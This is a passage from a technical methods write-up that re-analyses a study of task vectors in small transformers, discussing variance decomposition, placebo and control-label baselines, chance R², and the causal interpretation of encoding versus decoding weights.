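The arithmetic combines two analyses that do not match exactly, since they weight the cells differently and the analysis of variance uses only the last position. The results still look sound. At layers 0, 1, 2 and 5, where we can derive the joint R² without assuming the published range, it falls inside that range. The additive R² at layers 3, 4 and 5 is 0.86, 0.58 and 0.49, close to the 0.90, 0.60 and 0.52 that Yan and colleagues obtained with simplex coefficients. Their values are slightly higher, which makes sense because their coefficients can adapt to each hidden state.

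Between layers 2 and 5, the task's unique share falls by about a quarter. Its partial R² falls much further, mostly because the part of the hidden state that no predictor explains grows. At layer 2, the token and logits leave about 10 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the task explains 7 of those 10 percentage points. At layer 5, they leave about 12 per cent, and the task explains 5 of those 12 points. The variance that no predictor explains therefore rises from 3 to 7 per cent. If it had stayed at 3 per cent, the partial R² would have fallen only to about 0.63.

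Layer 3 has the same partial R² as layer 2, but its joint R² could lie anywhere in the published range, so the task's unique share there could be as high as 20 per cent. The decline to layer 5 may therefore be much steeper from layer 3 than from layer 2.

The conversion also corrects two statements in the paper. The first is that the model's own prediction accounts for "0.86 of the residual stream" in the last layers. That figure is the logits' share of the variance that task and token leave unexplained. As a share of the total variance, the logits add about 44 per cent. The second is that the current token makes the largest unique contribution at every depth. At layer 5 the logits contribute more, because their partial R² is 0.86 against the token's 0.73, and within a single regression a higher partial R² always means a larger gain in explained variance. The token adds about 19 per cent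 of the total variance at that layer.

The stated range for the token through layer 3 is 0.89 to 0.94. At layer 2, this seemingly narrow range corresponds to a range of 25 to 47 per cent of the total variance.

The task component can be large even when its unique share is small. In their comparison of estimators, Yan and colleagues describe token variance and task variance as comparable at layer 3. Together the two explain about 86 per cent of the variance, so the task on its own must explain roughly two fifths. Its unique share is only 7 to 20 per cent because the logits can explain much of the same variance. Either the task's marginal R² or its sum of squares in the analysis of variance measures the size of the task component without depending on the logits.

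### How much of the interaction the logits absorb

Yan and colleagues say that including the logits absorbs "essentially all" of the late-layer interaction. They conclude that the breakdown of additivity is only apparent and comes from components of the hidden state that compute the next-token prediction.

At layer 5, the interaction makes up 0.995 × 0.512 = 0.509 of the total variance, and adding the logits to the additive model raises the share of variance explained by 0.442. If all of that gain comes from the interaction, the logits absorb 87 per cent of the interaction. Some of the gain might come from variance within cells, but there is too little of that variance to bring the figure below 86 per cent. At layer 4, the ranges in the table imply a figure between 82 and 87 per cent.

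The logits absorb most of the interaction, but not essentially all of it. At layer 5, the interaction they do not absorb is nearly 7 per cent of the total variance, which is more than the task's unique share there. Layers 1 and 5 have the same joint R² of about 0.93, but nearly all the unexplained variance at layer 1 lies within cells, while at layer 5 nearly all of it is leftover interaction.

What the regression leaves unexplained may still be related to the prediction, because the regression can only fit linear functions of the logits. If the model also stores the probabilities, as the construction in the paper's proof does at an intermediate step, the logits would capture them imperfectly. This is speculation, but adding the predicted probabilities to the regression could test it.

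Whether 87 per cent is high depends on how much six unrelated predictors would explain. Late in the context, each logit is close to a list of 18 numbers, one per cell, and almost any six such lists would fit part of the ten-dimensional interaction.

A placebo comparison measures how large that part is. Each of the 18 combinations of task and token gets six random numbers, which all hidden states in that combination share. The regression is then refit with these numbers in place of the logits. Repeating this many times with new random numbers gives a distribution for the share of the interaction that random numbers absorb, which can be compared with the share that the real logits absorb.

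If the cells are equally common, the average result can be calculated without simulation. Once task and token effects are removed, the six random columns span a random six-dimensional subspace of the ten-dimensional interaction space. On average, a random subspace captures a fraction of any fixed vector's squared length equal to the subspace's dimension divided by that of the whole space, so the placebo would absorb about 60 per cent of the interaction. Yan and colleagues use the same principle elsewhere in the paper when they compare a learned two-dimensional subspace with 2,000 random ones in the 128-dimensional hidden space. The average overlap in that comparison is 2/128, or about 0.016.

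The logits absorb 27 percentage points more than meaningless placebo columns would, which is about two thirds of what the placebo leaves unabsorbed. If the logits effectively vary only in the five directions that affect the prediction, the fair baseline is 50 per cent, and the logits exceed it by more than 27 points.

How much the placebo share varies from draw to draw depends on the shape of the interaction. If the interaction followed a single pattern across the cells, the placebo share would have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and about one draw in twelve would exceed 87 per cent. If the interaction were spread evenly over all ten dimensions, every draw would give exactly 60 per cent. The true shape is probably between these extremes, so the logits are likely doing better than chance, but it is not possible to tell from the published figures by how much.

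Layer 5 poses a further difficulty. Yan and colleagues note that the logits are a linear function of the deepest hidden state, so the regression at that layer predicts the hidden state partly from six of its own projections. Six random projections of the same hidden state would make a tougher placebo, because they pick up its strongest patterns more readily than its weak ones. If the interaction had six dimensions or fewer, these random projections would generally absorb all of it without representing any prediction. A better test would replace the model's logits with the true log-probabilities from the transition matrices, which the analyst knows in this experiment and which do not come from the hidden state.

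The placebo also changes how we should read the overlaps between predictors. Yan and colleagues report an R² of 0.36 between task and logits and 0.35 between token and logits, and take these as a sign that the logits share information with both. They do not say which variable predicts which. If the logits predict the indicators, both values are almost exactly what chance would give, because 18 cells have 17 independent differences and six random columns would therefore give an R² of 6/17, or about 0.35, for both task and token.

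The task's unique share can similarly include some of the interaction. With placebo columns in place of the logits, the task's expected gain is half of its own variance plus a tenth of the interaction's variance. The tenth appears because the random columns use six dimensions to fit task and interaction together, and adding the task indicators frees some of those dimensions to fit the interaction. At layer 5, a tenth of the interaction's variance is 5 per cent of the total, as much as the task's unique share. The logits are not random columns, so we can't subtract the placebo figure from the measured share. But the task's 5 per cent share is only weak evidence that the task remains a separate additive component in the last layer.

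### Why the logits do not abolish the interaction

At layer 5, the effect of switching tasks varies strongly with the current token, and this would be true even if the logits accounted for all of the interaction. The interaction share depends only on the 18 cell means, and adding a predictor to the regression does not change them.

Any interaction that the logits absorb comes from the part of the prediction that depends on task and token jointly. If each logit were a task effect plus a token effect, the task and token indicators would already fit it exactly, and the logits would add nothing to the regression.

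The correct prediction must depend jointly on the task and the current token. For example, token b might follow token a with probability 0.6 under the first matrix and 0.1 under the second, with these probabilities swapped after token c. The log-probability of b is then the same under both matrices when averaged over a and c, and the same after both tokens when averaged over the matrices. The task effect and the token effect are therefore both zero, and only the interaction separates a good prediction from a bad one. Random transition matrices rarely produce an exact reversal, but they produce many partial ones.

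The regression still suggests that much of the interaction in the late layers is the upcoming prediction, because the logits appear to outperform the placebo. We would not expect them to if the model kept a different code for each token under each task along directions unrelated to its output. Yan and colleagues describe the late layers as having "task-specific token encodings" in their main text and deny a genuine interaction in the appendix. These descriptions are compatible, since a prediction that the model looks up by task and token is a task-specific encoding of the token.

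If the interaction comes from the prediction, it should be small when the prediction does not depend jointly on task and token. The dice experiment tests this with tokens that are drawn independently, so the best prediction depends only on the task. The network has the same number of layers, heads and dimensions as the one in the Markov-chain experiment, but its interaction share never exceeds 0.013. At layer 5 the share is 0.004, compared with 0.512 in the Markov-chain model. Being close to the output therefore does not by itself make the hidden state non-additive.

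In-context linear regression lies between the two. Each task has its own weights, so the effect of the input on the correct prediction depends on the task. Yan and colleagues report these shares for every second layer of the 16-layer model, from layer 4:

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction share | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.081 | 0.117 |
| Unexplained by the full model | 0.075 | 0.084 | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.045 |

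The interaction again grows in the second half of the network, but it stays far smaller than in the Markov-chain experiment. A hidden state that contained only the prediction would have an interaction share of about two thirds on average, because averaging three independent weight vectors cancels two thirds of their squared length. The share is probably this small because the prediction here is a single number, which can occupy one direction of the hidden state while the six inputs and much else occupy others. A prediction over six tokens has five free numbers and may take up correspondingly more of the hidden state.

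These contrasts suggest that the interaction reflects the prediction, but three experiments cannot settle the question. The dice model also has an easier task to infer and fewer distinct predictions to store. Either difference might help keep its hidden states additive.

The dice experiment also shows how the full regression could mislead. Yan and colleagues ran that regression only on the Markov chains, but its result for dice is easy to predict. Late in the context, a well-trained model makes only three different predictions, one per task, so the logits carry the same information as the task label. Adding the task label to a regression that already includes the logits would barely improve the fit, even at a layer where the three task vectors are large and clearly separated. The task's unique share would be close to zero because of the choice of predictors, and an analyst who used it to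 measure the task component would wrongly conclude that there was none.

### Choosing a layer for task vectors

Based on the regression, Yan and colleagues recommend layers 2 and 3 of the Markov-chain model for extracting task vectors. The task's partial R² is the same at both layers, but the interaction share rises from 1.9 per cent at layer 2 to 12.5 per cent at layer 3, where the task component is probably also larger. Because a task vector at layer 2 describes nearly the same shift after every token, that layer is the better choice for a study that depends on additivity. Layer 3 may suit a study that needs a strong task signal and where some variation between tokens is acceptable. Yan and colleagues use layer 3 to compare different estimators of the task vector.

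For the rest of their paper, they select layers by another criterion, the task-subspace R², which measures how much of the variance of hidden states from held-out sequences lies in the plane of the task vectors. They take a band of layers around the one with the highest R², which gives layers 2 to 4 for the Markov chains, 1 to 4 for the dice and 9 to 12 for linear regression. The criterion is easy to compute and does not involve the logits.

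A layer can have much of its variance in the task plane without being additive, because its activations can still shift by a different amount or in a different direction for each token. The paper describes the interaction as small within these bands. That is fair for the dice and linear regression, where the reported interaction shares reach 0.013 and 0.081, but the band for the Markov chains includes layer 4, where the share is 0.42. An average over that band therefore mixes layers where the additive model holds with one where it fails.

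Yan and colleagues warn that in the Markov-chain and linear regression models, a task vector extracted from the last layers satisfies neither the additive form nor its extension to mixtures of tasks, and so also fails their requirement that the mixture weights match the posterior. Elsewhere in the appendix, they show that the simplex coefficients track the posterior even more closely at layer 5 than at a middle layer. These findings are compatible because averaging over tokens still gives each task a distinct mean at layer 5, so the coefficients can identify the task even though the additive form explains only about half of the variance.

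The right layer therefore depends on the purpose. A researcher who only wants to read off the task can use a late layer. One who wants to add a task vector to a hidden state, or swap one task vector for another, needs the shift to be right for the specific token. Half of the variation among cell means is in the interaction, so the average shift may be a poor guide to the shift for any particular token.

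Layer numbers do not transfer between models, even similar ones. Yan and colleagues trained another six-layer transformer on Markov chains over eight tokens, with 64 rarer tasks alongside the three main ones. Its interaction share at layer 3 was 0.254, about twice the value in the original experiment. It is safer to compute the interaction share at every layer of the model being studied and, among the layers where the share is acceptably low, choose the one with the largest task component. There is no established threshold for an acceptable share, and the choice can change the result: layer 3 in the original experiment would meet a limit of 15 per cent but not one of 5 per cent.

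## Checking that the decomposition is not an artefact

### How much unrelated predictors explain

Least squares explains some variance even when the predictors are unrelated to the hidden states, because it uses whichever coefficients fit best. The analyst should work out the R² expected by chance before interpreting any measured R².

Take n independent rows and p predictors besides the intercept, and shuffle the hidden states among the rows so that any link to the predictors disappears. After centring, the n values of one coordinate sum to zero, which leaves n − 1 free dimensions, and the predictors span p of these. As with the placebo columns, the share that the fit captures on average is the ratio of these dimensions:

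chance R² = p/(n − 1).

This is exact when averaged over all shuffles, whatever the distribution of the hidden states. It also holds for the R² pooled over all 128 coordinates, because shuffling does not change the total variance of any coordinate.

The full regression in the Markov-chain experiment has 13 predictors. If each of the 8,192 sequences counts as one row, the R² expected by chance is 13/8,191, or 0.0016, so overfitting can't explain a joint R² above 0.9. But if an analyst gives a pretrained model ten prompts for each of 12 tasks, the regression has 11 task indicators and 120 rows. Chance R² is then 11/119, or 0.09, so an observed R² of 0.09 may not reflect any real effect of task.

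The chance level of a partial R² is q/(n − 1 − r), where q is the number of columns in the group and r the number in the other groups. For the two task indicators this gives 2/8,180, or about 0.0002. The task's partial R² of 0.03 to 0.05 at layers 0 and 1 is over a hundred times larger, so it is not noise. It may come from token frequencies, which differ between the three chains. A single round of attention can pool these frequencies.

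R² needs a correction when the sample is small. Adjusted R², which is 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1), averages zero for unrelated predictors. In the study with 120 prompts, it lowers an R² of 0.30 to 0.23. Computing R² on new data is a more direct check, and there unrelated predictors give a value around zero or slightly below. If R² is much lower on new data than on the data used to fit the coefficients, the regression has overfitted.

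### Treating the sequence as the unit

The chance formula assumes independent rows, but the Markov-chain regression takes twenty rows from each sequence. They share a task and most of their history, so anything peculiar to the sequence can recur in all twenty. For a predictor that stays constant within a sequence, such as the task, the effective number of rows is

N m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of sequences, m the number of positions from each, and ρ the correlation between residuals from the same sequence. With N = 8,192 and m = 20, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 163,840 rows to about 56,500, and a correlation of 1 reduces them to 8,192. The current token changes from position to position, so its effective number of rows stays closer to the full count.

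Treating positions from the same prompt as independent makes little difference with thousands of sequences, but it could invalidate the results with 120 prompts. Twenty positions per prompt would give 2,400 rows and an apparent chance level of 11/2,399, or 0.005. If the hidden states vary mostly between prompts and very little within them, the true chance level is still about 0.09. An R² of 0.08 would then appear to be seventeen times the chance level when it is slightly below chance.

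When splitting the data, the analyst should put all the positions of a sequence in the same half, either fitting or test. Otherwise the task means absorb each prompt's peculiarities, and the reappearance of the same prompts in the test half makes the fit look better than it is. A bootstrap should likewise draw whole sequences with replacement and refit the regression each time.

To test the task's marginal R² by permutation, the analyst shuffles the task labels among sequences, giving all twenty positions in a sequence the same new label. The partial R² needs a different method, because shuffling the labels also destroys their correlation with the logits. Freedman and Lane's method preserves that correlation. The analyst fits the regression without the task, shuffles its residuals in whole-sequence blocks, adds them back to the fitted values and computes the task's partial R² on the result.

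Yan and colleagues report neither a chance level nor a held-out R² for their regression, though with so many sequences neither would make much difference. They did check how stable the task plane was in related models that also had many rare tasks. They estimated the plane separately from each half of the sequences and measured the overlap as the mean squared cosine of the angles between the two planes, which is 1 for identical planes and about 0.016 on average for random ones. The overlap ranged from 0.92 to 0.999.

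Measuring how the results vary between trained models requires new transition matrices and new training runs, because resampling sequences cannot show that variation. At 13 minutes each, ten more models would take a little over two hours to train.

### Control labels

Decoding probes have a related problem, since a flexible probe can score well by memorizing. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that learns to label the word "walk" as a verb without using its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They also trained the probe on a control task, in which each distinct word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The probe can only learn these labels word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task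 minus its accuracy on the control task. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that we cannot tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

The method assumes that the hidden states do not encode the random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on this. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on random word labels, only about 20 points less than on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other evidence in the study suggested the opposite. The probe probably did well on random labels because hidden states encode which word is present, so they contain information about any labelling of words, including a random one.

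More recent controls test a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. At the layers the study focuses on, all 50 probes outperform the shuffled-label control. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) is higher by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

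An encoding regression with a few indicators can't memorize much, and the formula for chance R² already gives how much. Assigning random labels to whole sequences therefore only confirms the formula or shows that the rows are less independent than the analyst thought. A more useful control preserves some structure in the data that could produce a high R² without any task effect.

Copying Hewitt and Liang's design directly would be misleading here. If we randomly assign the six tokens to three groups of two and treat the group as a made-up task, the groups explain on average 2/5 of the variance between tokens, by the chance formula with p = 2 and n = 6. The token accounts for almost all of the variance at layer 0, so this meaningless label would explain nearly 40 per cent of the total variance there and the real task almost nothing, which would only confirm that the layer encodes tokens.

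A better control for the task is to take one position from each sequence and shuffle the task labels only among sequences with the same current token. The shuffle preserves how often each token occurs under each task but breaks every other link between task and hidden state. If the real labels explain no more than the shuffled ones, the apparent task effect comes from token frequencies. In the Markov-chain experiment, the shuffled labels should explain very little, because task and token are nearly unrelated.

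In pretrained models, the wording of the prompt is a more serious alternative explanation. If an analyst writes three templates for each of 12 tasks, randomly assigning the 36 templates to 12 groups of three would explain on average 11/35, or 31 per cent, of the variance between templates, so grouping them by task has to explain more than that. Prompts that contain no task provide another baseline, and the placebo columns described earlier provide one for the logits.

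*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a convenient way to report a regression's error relative to a control. It averages the error over ten shuffles of the targets and reports one minus the ratio of the real error to this control error. If the error is the unexplained share of variance and the control is at its chance level, the result equals adjusted R². With a structured control, the same formula gives the fraction by which unexplained variance is lower with the real labels than with the control.

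### Other ways to estimate the task vectors

To check whether their result depends on the choice of estimator, Yan and colleagues compared the class means with four alternatives at layer 3 of the Markov-chain model. The first, diagonal discriminant analysis, divides each coordinate of the class means by its standard deviation within classes. The next two use no task labels. They find the directions of greatest variance by principal component analysis (PCA) and then sort the hidden states into three clusters. One first conditions on the current token, while the other pools all tokens. The last is a set of random vectors with the same lengths as the task vectors.

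| Estimator | Interpolation R² | Distance from posterior | Same most likely task | R² for posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Diagonal discriminant analysis | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PCA, token-conditioned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PCA, pooled | 0.81 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Random vectors | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

Interpolation R² measures how well a position mean, a token encoding and a mixture of the three vectors together reconstruct the hidden state. Random vectors still reach 0.58 because every estimator uses the same position means and token encodings, which account for most of the fit. A random plane captures almost none of the remaining variance.

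The class means therefore add about 0.32 to what the other terms explain, and this increment is the part that tests the task vectors. Pooled PCA adds 0.23, 72 per cent as much, which is a bigger shortfall than the difference between 0.81 and 0.90 suggests. It does worse because token variance at this layer is comparable to task variance, so its leading directions mix the two. In a model with 64 additional rare tasks, the largest coefficient corresponded to the right task at only 51 per cent of positions with pooled PCA, compared with 99 per cent with token-conditioned PCA.

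The comparison with the posterior separates real from random vectors much more sharply, scoring 0.98 for the real vectors and 0.16 for the random ones. It uses only the coefficients on the three vectors, so the token encodings cannot raise the score. The coefficients on a random plane reflect the token about as much as the task, so they are mostly noise. Agreement on the most likely task is less useful with only three tasks, because random vectors that happen to get two of them right would score about 0.67.

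The agreement between estimators proves less than the four matching rows might suggest. Discriminant analysis starts from the same class means and rotates them only slightly, with cosines of at least 0.94. The two clustering methods sorted the sequences perfectly by task, so they also averaged within tasks. The important finding is that clustering recovered the tasks without labels, which rules out the possibility that the labels imposed the structure. The test also covers only one layer, where the interaction share is 12.5 per cent. Estimators might disagree more in the last two layers, which would suggest that no single vector represents each task.

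### Comparing the coefficients with the exact posterior

The exact posterior depends only on the tokens and the transition matrices, so it gives a model-independent standard for checking the simplex coefficients. It starts at 1/3 for each task because the first token carries no information about the matrix.

To compute the coefficients, Yan and colleagues subtract the position mean from the hidden state and look for the weighted sum of task vectors closest to the result, with weights that sum to one. Using the third task vector as an anchor turns this into a least-squares problem with two unknowns:

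h̄(t) − θ(3) ≈ β(1)[θ(1) − θ(3)] + β(2)[θ(2) − θ(3)], with β(3) = 1 − β(1) − β(2).

These weights can be negative or greater than one. To make them nonnegative, we subtract the same amount from each and set any negative result to zero, choosing the amount so that the weights still sum to one. For example, (0.80, 0.35, −0.15) becomes (0.725, 0.275, 0) after subtracting 0.075.

This procedure does not fit the coefficients to the posterior, so it is a stricter test than the regression of Shai and colleagues, which learned a map from hidden states to beliefs. The R² of 0.98 does come from regressing the posterior on the coefficients, so it would not reveal a consistent error of scale, but the Hellinger distance in the table would. That distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When the posterior is certain, a distance of 0.11 means that the coefficients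 put about 2.4 per cent of their weight on the wrong tasks, and a distance of 0.61 means that they put about 61 per cent there.

The nonnegativity constraint can itself make the coefficients agree with the posterior. Late in the context, the posterior is close to (1, 0, 0), and the constraint turns weights of (1.4, −0.1, −0.3) into (1, 0, 0), even though the hidden state lies far beyond the first task vector. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the constraint. The coefficients still followed the posterior closely in all three of their main experiments, so the constraint did not produce the match.

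Some of the agreement is automatic even without the constraint. The task vectors are averages of late hidden states, so the unconstrained coefficients of those states must average exactly 1 for the true task and 0 for the others. At the first token nothing depends on the task yet, and the coefficients average 1/3 each. The method therefore fixes both ends of the average curve, and only the path between them and the match for individual sequences can fail.

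A better test would use only positions where the posterior is still uncertain, for instance where no task has a probability above 0.9. Yan and colleagues' plots include these positions and show a close match there, but the R² of 0.98 may come largely from positions where the answer is already clear. A model that accumulated evidence at half the proper rate would match the posterior almost perfectly late in the context but be wrong in the middle.

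### A language on which the decomposition should fail

The checks so far would be more convincing if the method also failed where it should. Yan and colleagues provide such a case with the planted bracket language, in which a task is one of the 16,796 balanced strings of ten opening and ten closing brackets. Each sequence starts as 192 random symbols. Each position then has a one-in-four chance of receiving the next bracket of the string, so the whole string almost always fits. The next bracket depends on all the brackets so far, not just a fixed number of recent ones.

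Yan and colleagues measured how much variance remains once the task and the last three brackets are known. Almost none remained at some points in the string, but nearly all of it remained where a bracket had to match a distant partner. An additive model of task and recent tokens would fail badly at those points.

This result is hard to reconcile with another in the same paper. For bracket prefixes of 7 to 18 characters, the full prefix explains about 97 per cent of the variance at every layer. But the task is the whole string, so knowing the task and the position in it determines the prefix. The task should therefore explain at least as much of the variance. Both results can hold only if the spikes lie outside that range of lengths or if the first analysis conditioned on less than the full string.

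The comparisons between possible summaries of the past are easier to interpret. The number of brackets still open, the obvious compact summary, leaves 58 to 84 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, while the full prefix leaves only 2 to 4 per cent. Overfitting does not explain this gap, since there were at most 64 distinct prefixes at each length and over 16,000 samples. A separate decoding probe identified, with 98.6 per cent accuracy, which of 35 possible seven-bracket prefixes had occurred. The hidden state is therefore quite orderly, but it retains the full history, so a short list of predictors cannot describe it.

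A Markov chain can produce a similar failure if the analyst chooses the wrong predictors. In a chain of order w, the next token depends on the last w tokens. Yan and colleagues trained models on chains up to order 10 and measured the variance at layer 3 left unexplained by the task and the current token, then by the task and the last w tokens. The table sorts the results by the number of task-and-window combinations, calculated here for the three main tasks.

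| Vocabulary | Order | Combinations | Unexplained, current token | Unexplained, last w tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1 | 24 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 3 | 24 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 5 | 96 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 2 | 192 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 7 | 384 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 3 | 1,536 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 10 | 3,072 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 4 | 12,288 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 5 | 98,304 | 0.77 | 0.02 |

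A chain of order 10 looks almost as hard to explain as the brackets when the current token is the only predictor. Adding earlier tokens as predictors removes most of the chain's unexplained variance, but no fixed window of tokens would do so for the brackets.

The lowest values in the last column are doubtful, however. Every fit with fewer than 400 combinations leaves 13 to 18 per cent unexplained, and every fit with more than 1,500 leaves 8 per cent or less. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because a combination that occurs in only one sequence has no variance around its own mean and so seems perfectly explained. Yan and colleagues do not give the sample size for this comparison. If they used 1,024 sequences per task, as in their main analysis, the largest fit would have 32 combinations for every sequence. They summarize the unexplained share as 0.02 to 0.08 for all higher orders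 with eight tokens and for orders 7 and 10 with two, but their table has 0.13 for order 2 with eight tokens and 0.16 for order 7 with two.

Chance does not explain the large drops at order 2 and order 7, because even with 3,072 sequences the chance R² would be only about 0.06 and 0.12. For the higher orders with eight tokens, the analyst should estimate the means on one set of sequences and measure the unexplained variance on another. The posterior comparison does not have this weakness, since it uses only three task vectors. For chains of order 1 to 3, the average distance from the posterior was between 0.12 and 0.13, compared with 0.66 for random weights. This is better evidence that the description extends beyond first-order chains.

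Unexplained variance can also result from entering a factor in the wrong form. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage to divide numbers modulo 97. The output stage reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20 per cent. An encoding regression can miss a factor in a similar way if it enters a count or a remainder as a single number, because it can then fit only a linear effect. Using one indicator for each value allows any pattern, but it adds columns and raises the chance R².

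## Why a regression weight is not a causal feature

Passing all of these checks does not show that the model uses the task component. Three claims are distinct. The task is decodable if an analyst can recover it from the hidden state. It shifts the state if changing the rule behind the prompt changes the hidden state. Later layers use that shift if undoing it would change what they compute.

A decoding probe tests whether the task can be predicted from the hidden states. An encoding regression estimates how the hidden states shift with the task, and this estimate is causal if the experimenter assigned the tasks at random. Neither regression tests whether the model uses the task signal, because nobody altered the hidden states in the runs that produced the data.

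When tasks are assigned at random, a decoder can recover the task from the hidden state only if the task has shifted that state. However, the decoder's weights do not reliably show which part of the state the task affects.

### Decoding weights and encoding weights

Take a hidden state with two coordinates. The task z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and n is noise unrelated to the task:

h1 = z + n
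h2 = n.

If h1 is the task signal plus noise and h2 is the same noise alone, then h1 − h2 equals the task signal exactly, and the best linear decoder has weights (1, −1). An encoding regression, which predicts each coordinate from the task signal, gives (1, 0) because the task never affects h2. The decoder still gives h2 a weight as large as h1's, because subtracting h2 removes the noise from h1.

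Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this case to warn against reading a decoder's weights as a map of brain activity. In their version, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other only the heartbeat. They call the decoding weights a filter, which describes how to combine the measurements to extract a signal, and the encoding weights a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement.

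A filter can be converted to a pattern by regressing the hidden state on the decoder's output. Write W for the matrix of filters, with one column per decoded factor, Σ_h for the covariance matrix of the hidden state and Σ_s for the covariance matrix of the decoder outputs. The matrix of patterns is then

A = Σ_h W Σ_s⁻¹.

In the example, let the noise have variance v. The rows of Σ_h are (1 + v, v) and (v, v), so multiplying by the filter (1, −1) gives 1 + v − v = 1 for the first coordinate and v − v = 0 for the second. The decoder output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which matches the encoding regression. With only one decoder, the last factor only rescales the pattern. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* therefore omits it and multiplies the classifier's weights by the covariance of the inputs.

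If the decoder is an ordinary least-squares regression, its weights are Σ_h⁻¹ Cov(h, z), and multiplying them by Σ_h gives Cov(h, z). For two tasks, this covariance points along the difference between the class means. The pattern is longer than the encoding coefficient by a factor of 1/R², where R² measures the decoder's fit, because the pattern measures change per unit of decoder output. An analyst who has the task labels therefore gains nothing by training a least-squares decoder and converting it. The conversion is useful for interpreting a probe that already exists.

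An uninformative coordinate can get the largest weight. Haufe and colleagues construct two classes whose means differ only in the first of two channels. The first channel's correlation with the class is 0.83, and the second's is 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

They also ran a simulation with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10 per cent of the data and a distractor 60 per cent. Over 100 datasets, the weights of a logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalizing large weights raised this to 0.76, and a penalty that favours sparse weights raised it to 0.65, while converting the weights to patterns gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. The misleading weights were stable from one dataset to the next, so a significance test would have found them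 significant.

The filter can also matter for understanding the model, because a later layer that uses the task signal must separate it from the same noise as the decoder. If that layer reads h1 − h2, deleting h2 would damage the prediction even though the task has no effect on h2. Changing both coordinates by the same amount would not affect what the layer reads. The pattern describes how the task changes the state, while the filter describes how an ideal linear decoder would retrieve the task from it. Neither regression examines the weights of the later layers, which determine what the model retrieves.

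Saurez and colleagues propose measuring a feature by projecting the hidden state onto that feature's own direction. They acknowledge that this works if the state's other contents are nearly orthogonal to that direction. In the example, projecting onto the pattern (1, 0) returns h1, which is the task plus all the noise.

### What random assignment adds

Haufe and colleagues treat the weights of encoding models as interpretable in general. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) show in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* that a causal interpretation also requires the right kind of experiment. They distinguish a stimulus, which precedes the brain activity and which the experimenter can randomize, from a response, which follows it.

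If a brain signal and a stimulus are statistically dependent, either the stimulus affects the signal, the signal affects the stimulus, or something else affects both. Randomizing the stimulus rules out the last two. Nobody can randomize a response in the same way, so an encoding model of a response cannot distinguish a signal that causes the response from one that shares a cause with it.

The Markov-chain regression includes both a stimulus and a response. The task is a stimulus because Yan and colleagues chose a transition matrix at random for each sequence. The model computes the logits from the hidden states, so they are a response, and only the task's coefficient could have a causal meaning.

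Weichwald and colleagues also show how to interpret features by combining an encoding model with a decoding model. A feature that does not depend on the stimulus but helps to decode it provides context, like h2 above. If a feature depends on the stimulus but adds nothing once the decoder has the other features, the stimulus affects it only indirectly, through those features. They applied these rules to brain recordings from 18 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms over sensory, motor or visual areas appeared to respond directly, while some higher areas appeared to respond only through other brain processes.

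The rule for indirect effects is risky to apply to the coordinates of a hidden state. It assumes that variables are independent only when the causal structure requires it, and exact duplicates violate this assumption. If two coordinates were copies of each other, a decoder that had one would gain nothing from the other. The rule would then classify each as an indirect effect reached through the other, which cannot be true of both. Coordinates within a layer also do not affect one another, because the model computes them in parallel.

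Because tasks are assigned at random, the difference between two task means is a causal effect of the task. This effect is limited because the model receives only tokens, so the whole effect passes through the sequence. A model that stored the frequencies of token pairs and never identified a matrix would also have different mean hidden states under different tasks. To support the more specific claim that the model represents its belief about the task, we need to compare the coefficients with the exact posterior.

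Each token after the first depends on the one before it rather than being chosen at random, so the current token's coefficient could include some influence of the previous token. That influence would also make hidden states with the same task and current token differ from each other, but the within-cell share of variation is at most 7.1 per cent, so the distortion is probably small. An experimenter could remove the distortion by replacing the last token of a sequence with one chosen at random.

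### Overlapping predictors

Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state follows

h = βz + γg + ε,

where z is the task, g is another factor and ε is uncorrelated with both. All variables have mean zero. A regression on z alone has the slope

Cov(z, h)/Var(z) = β + γ Cov(z, g)/Var(z).

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It accounted for the extra 1.5 in the earlier example with unequal token frequencies.

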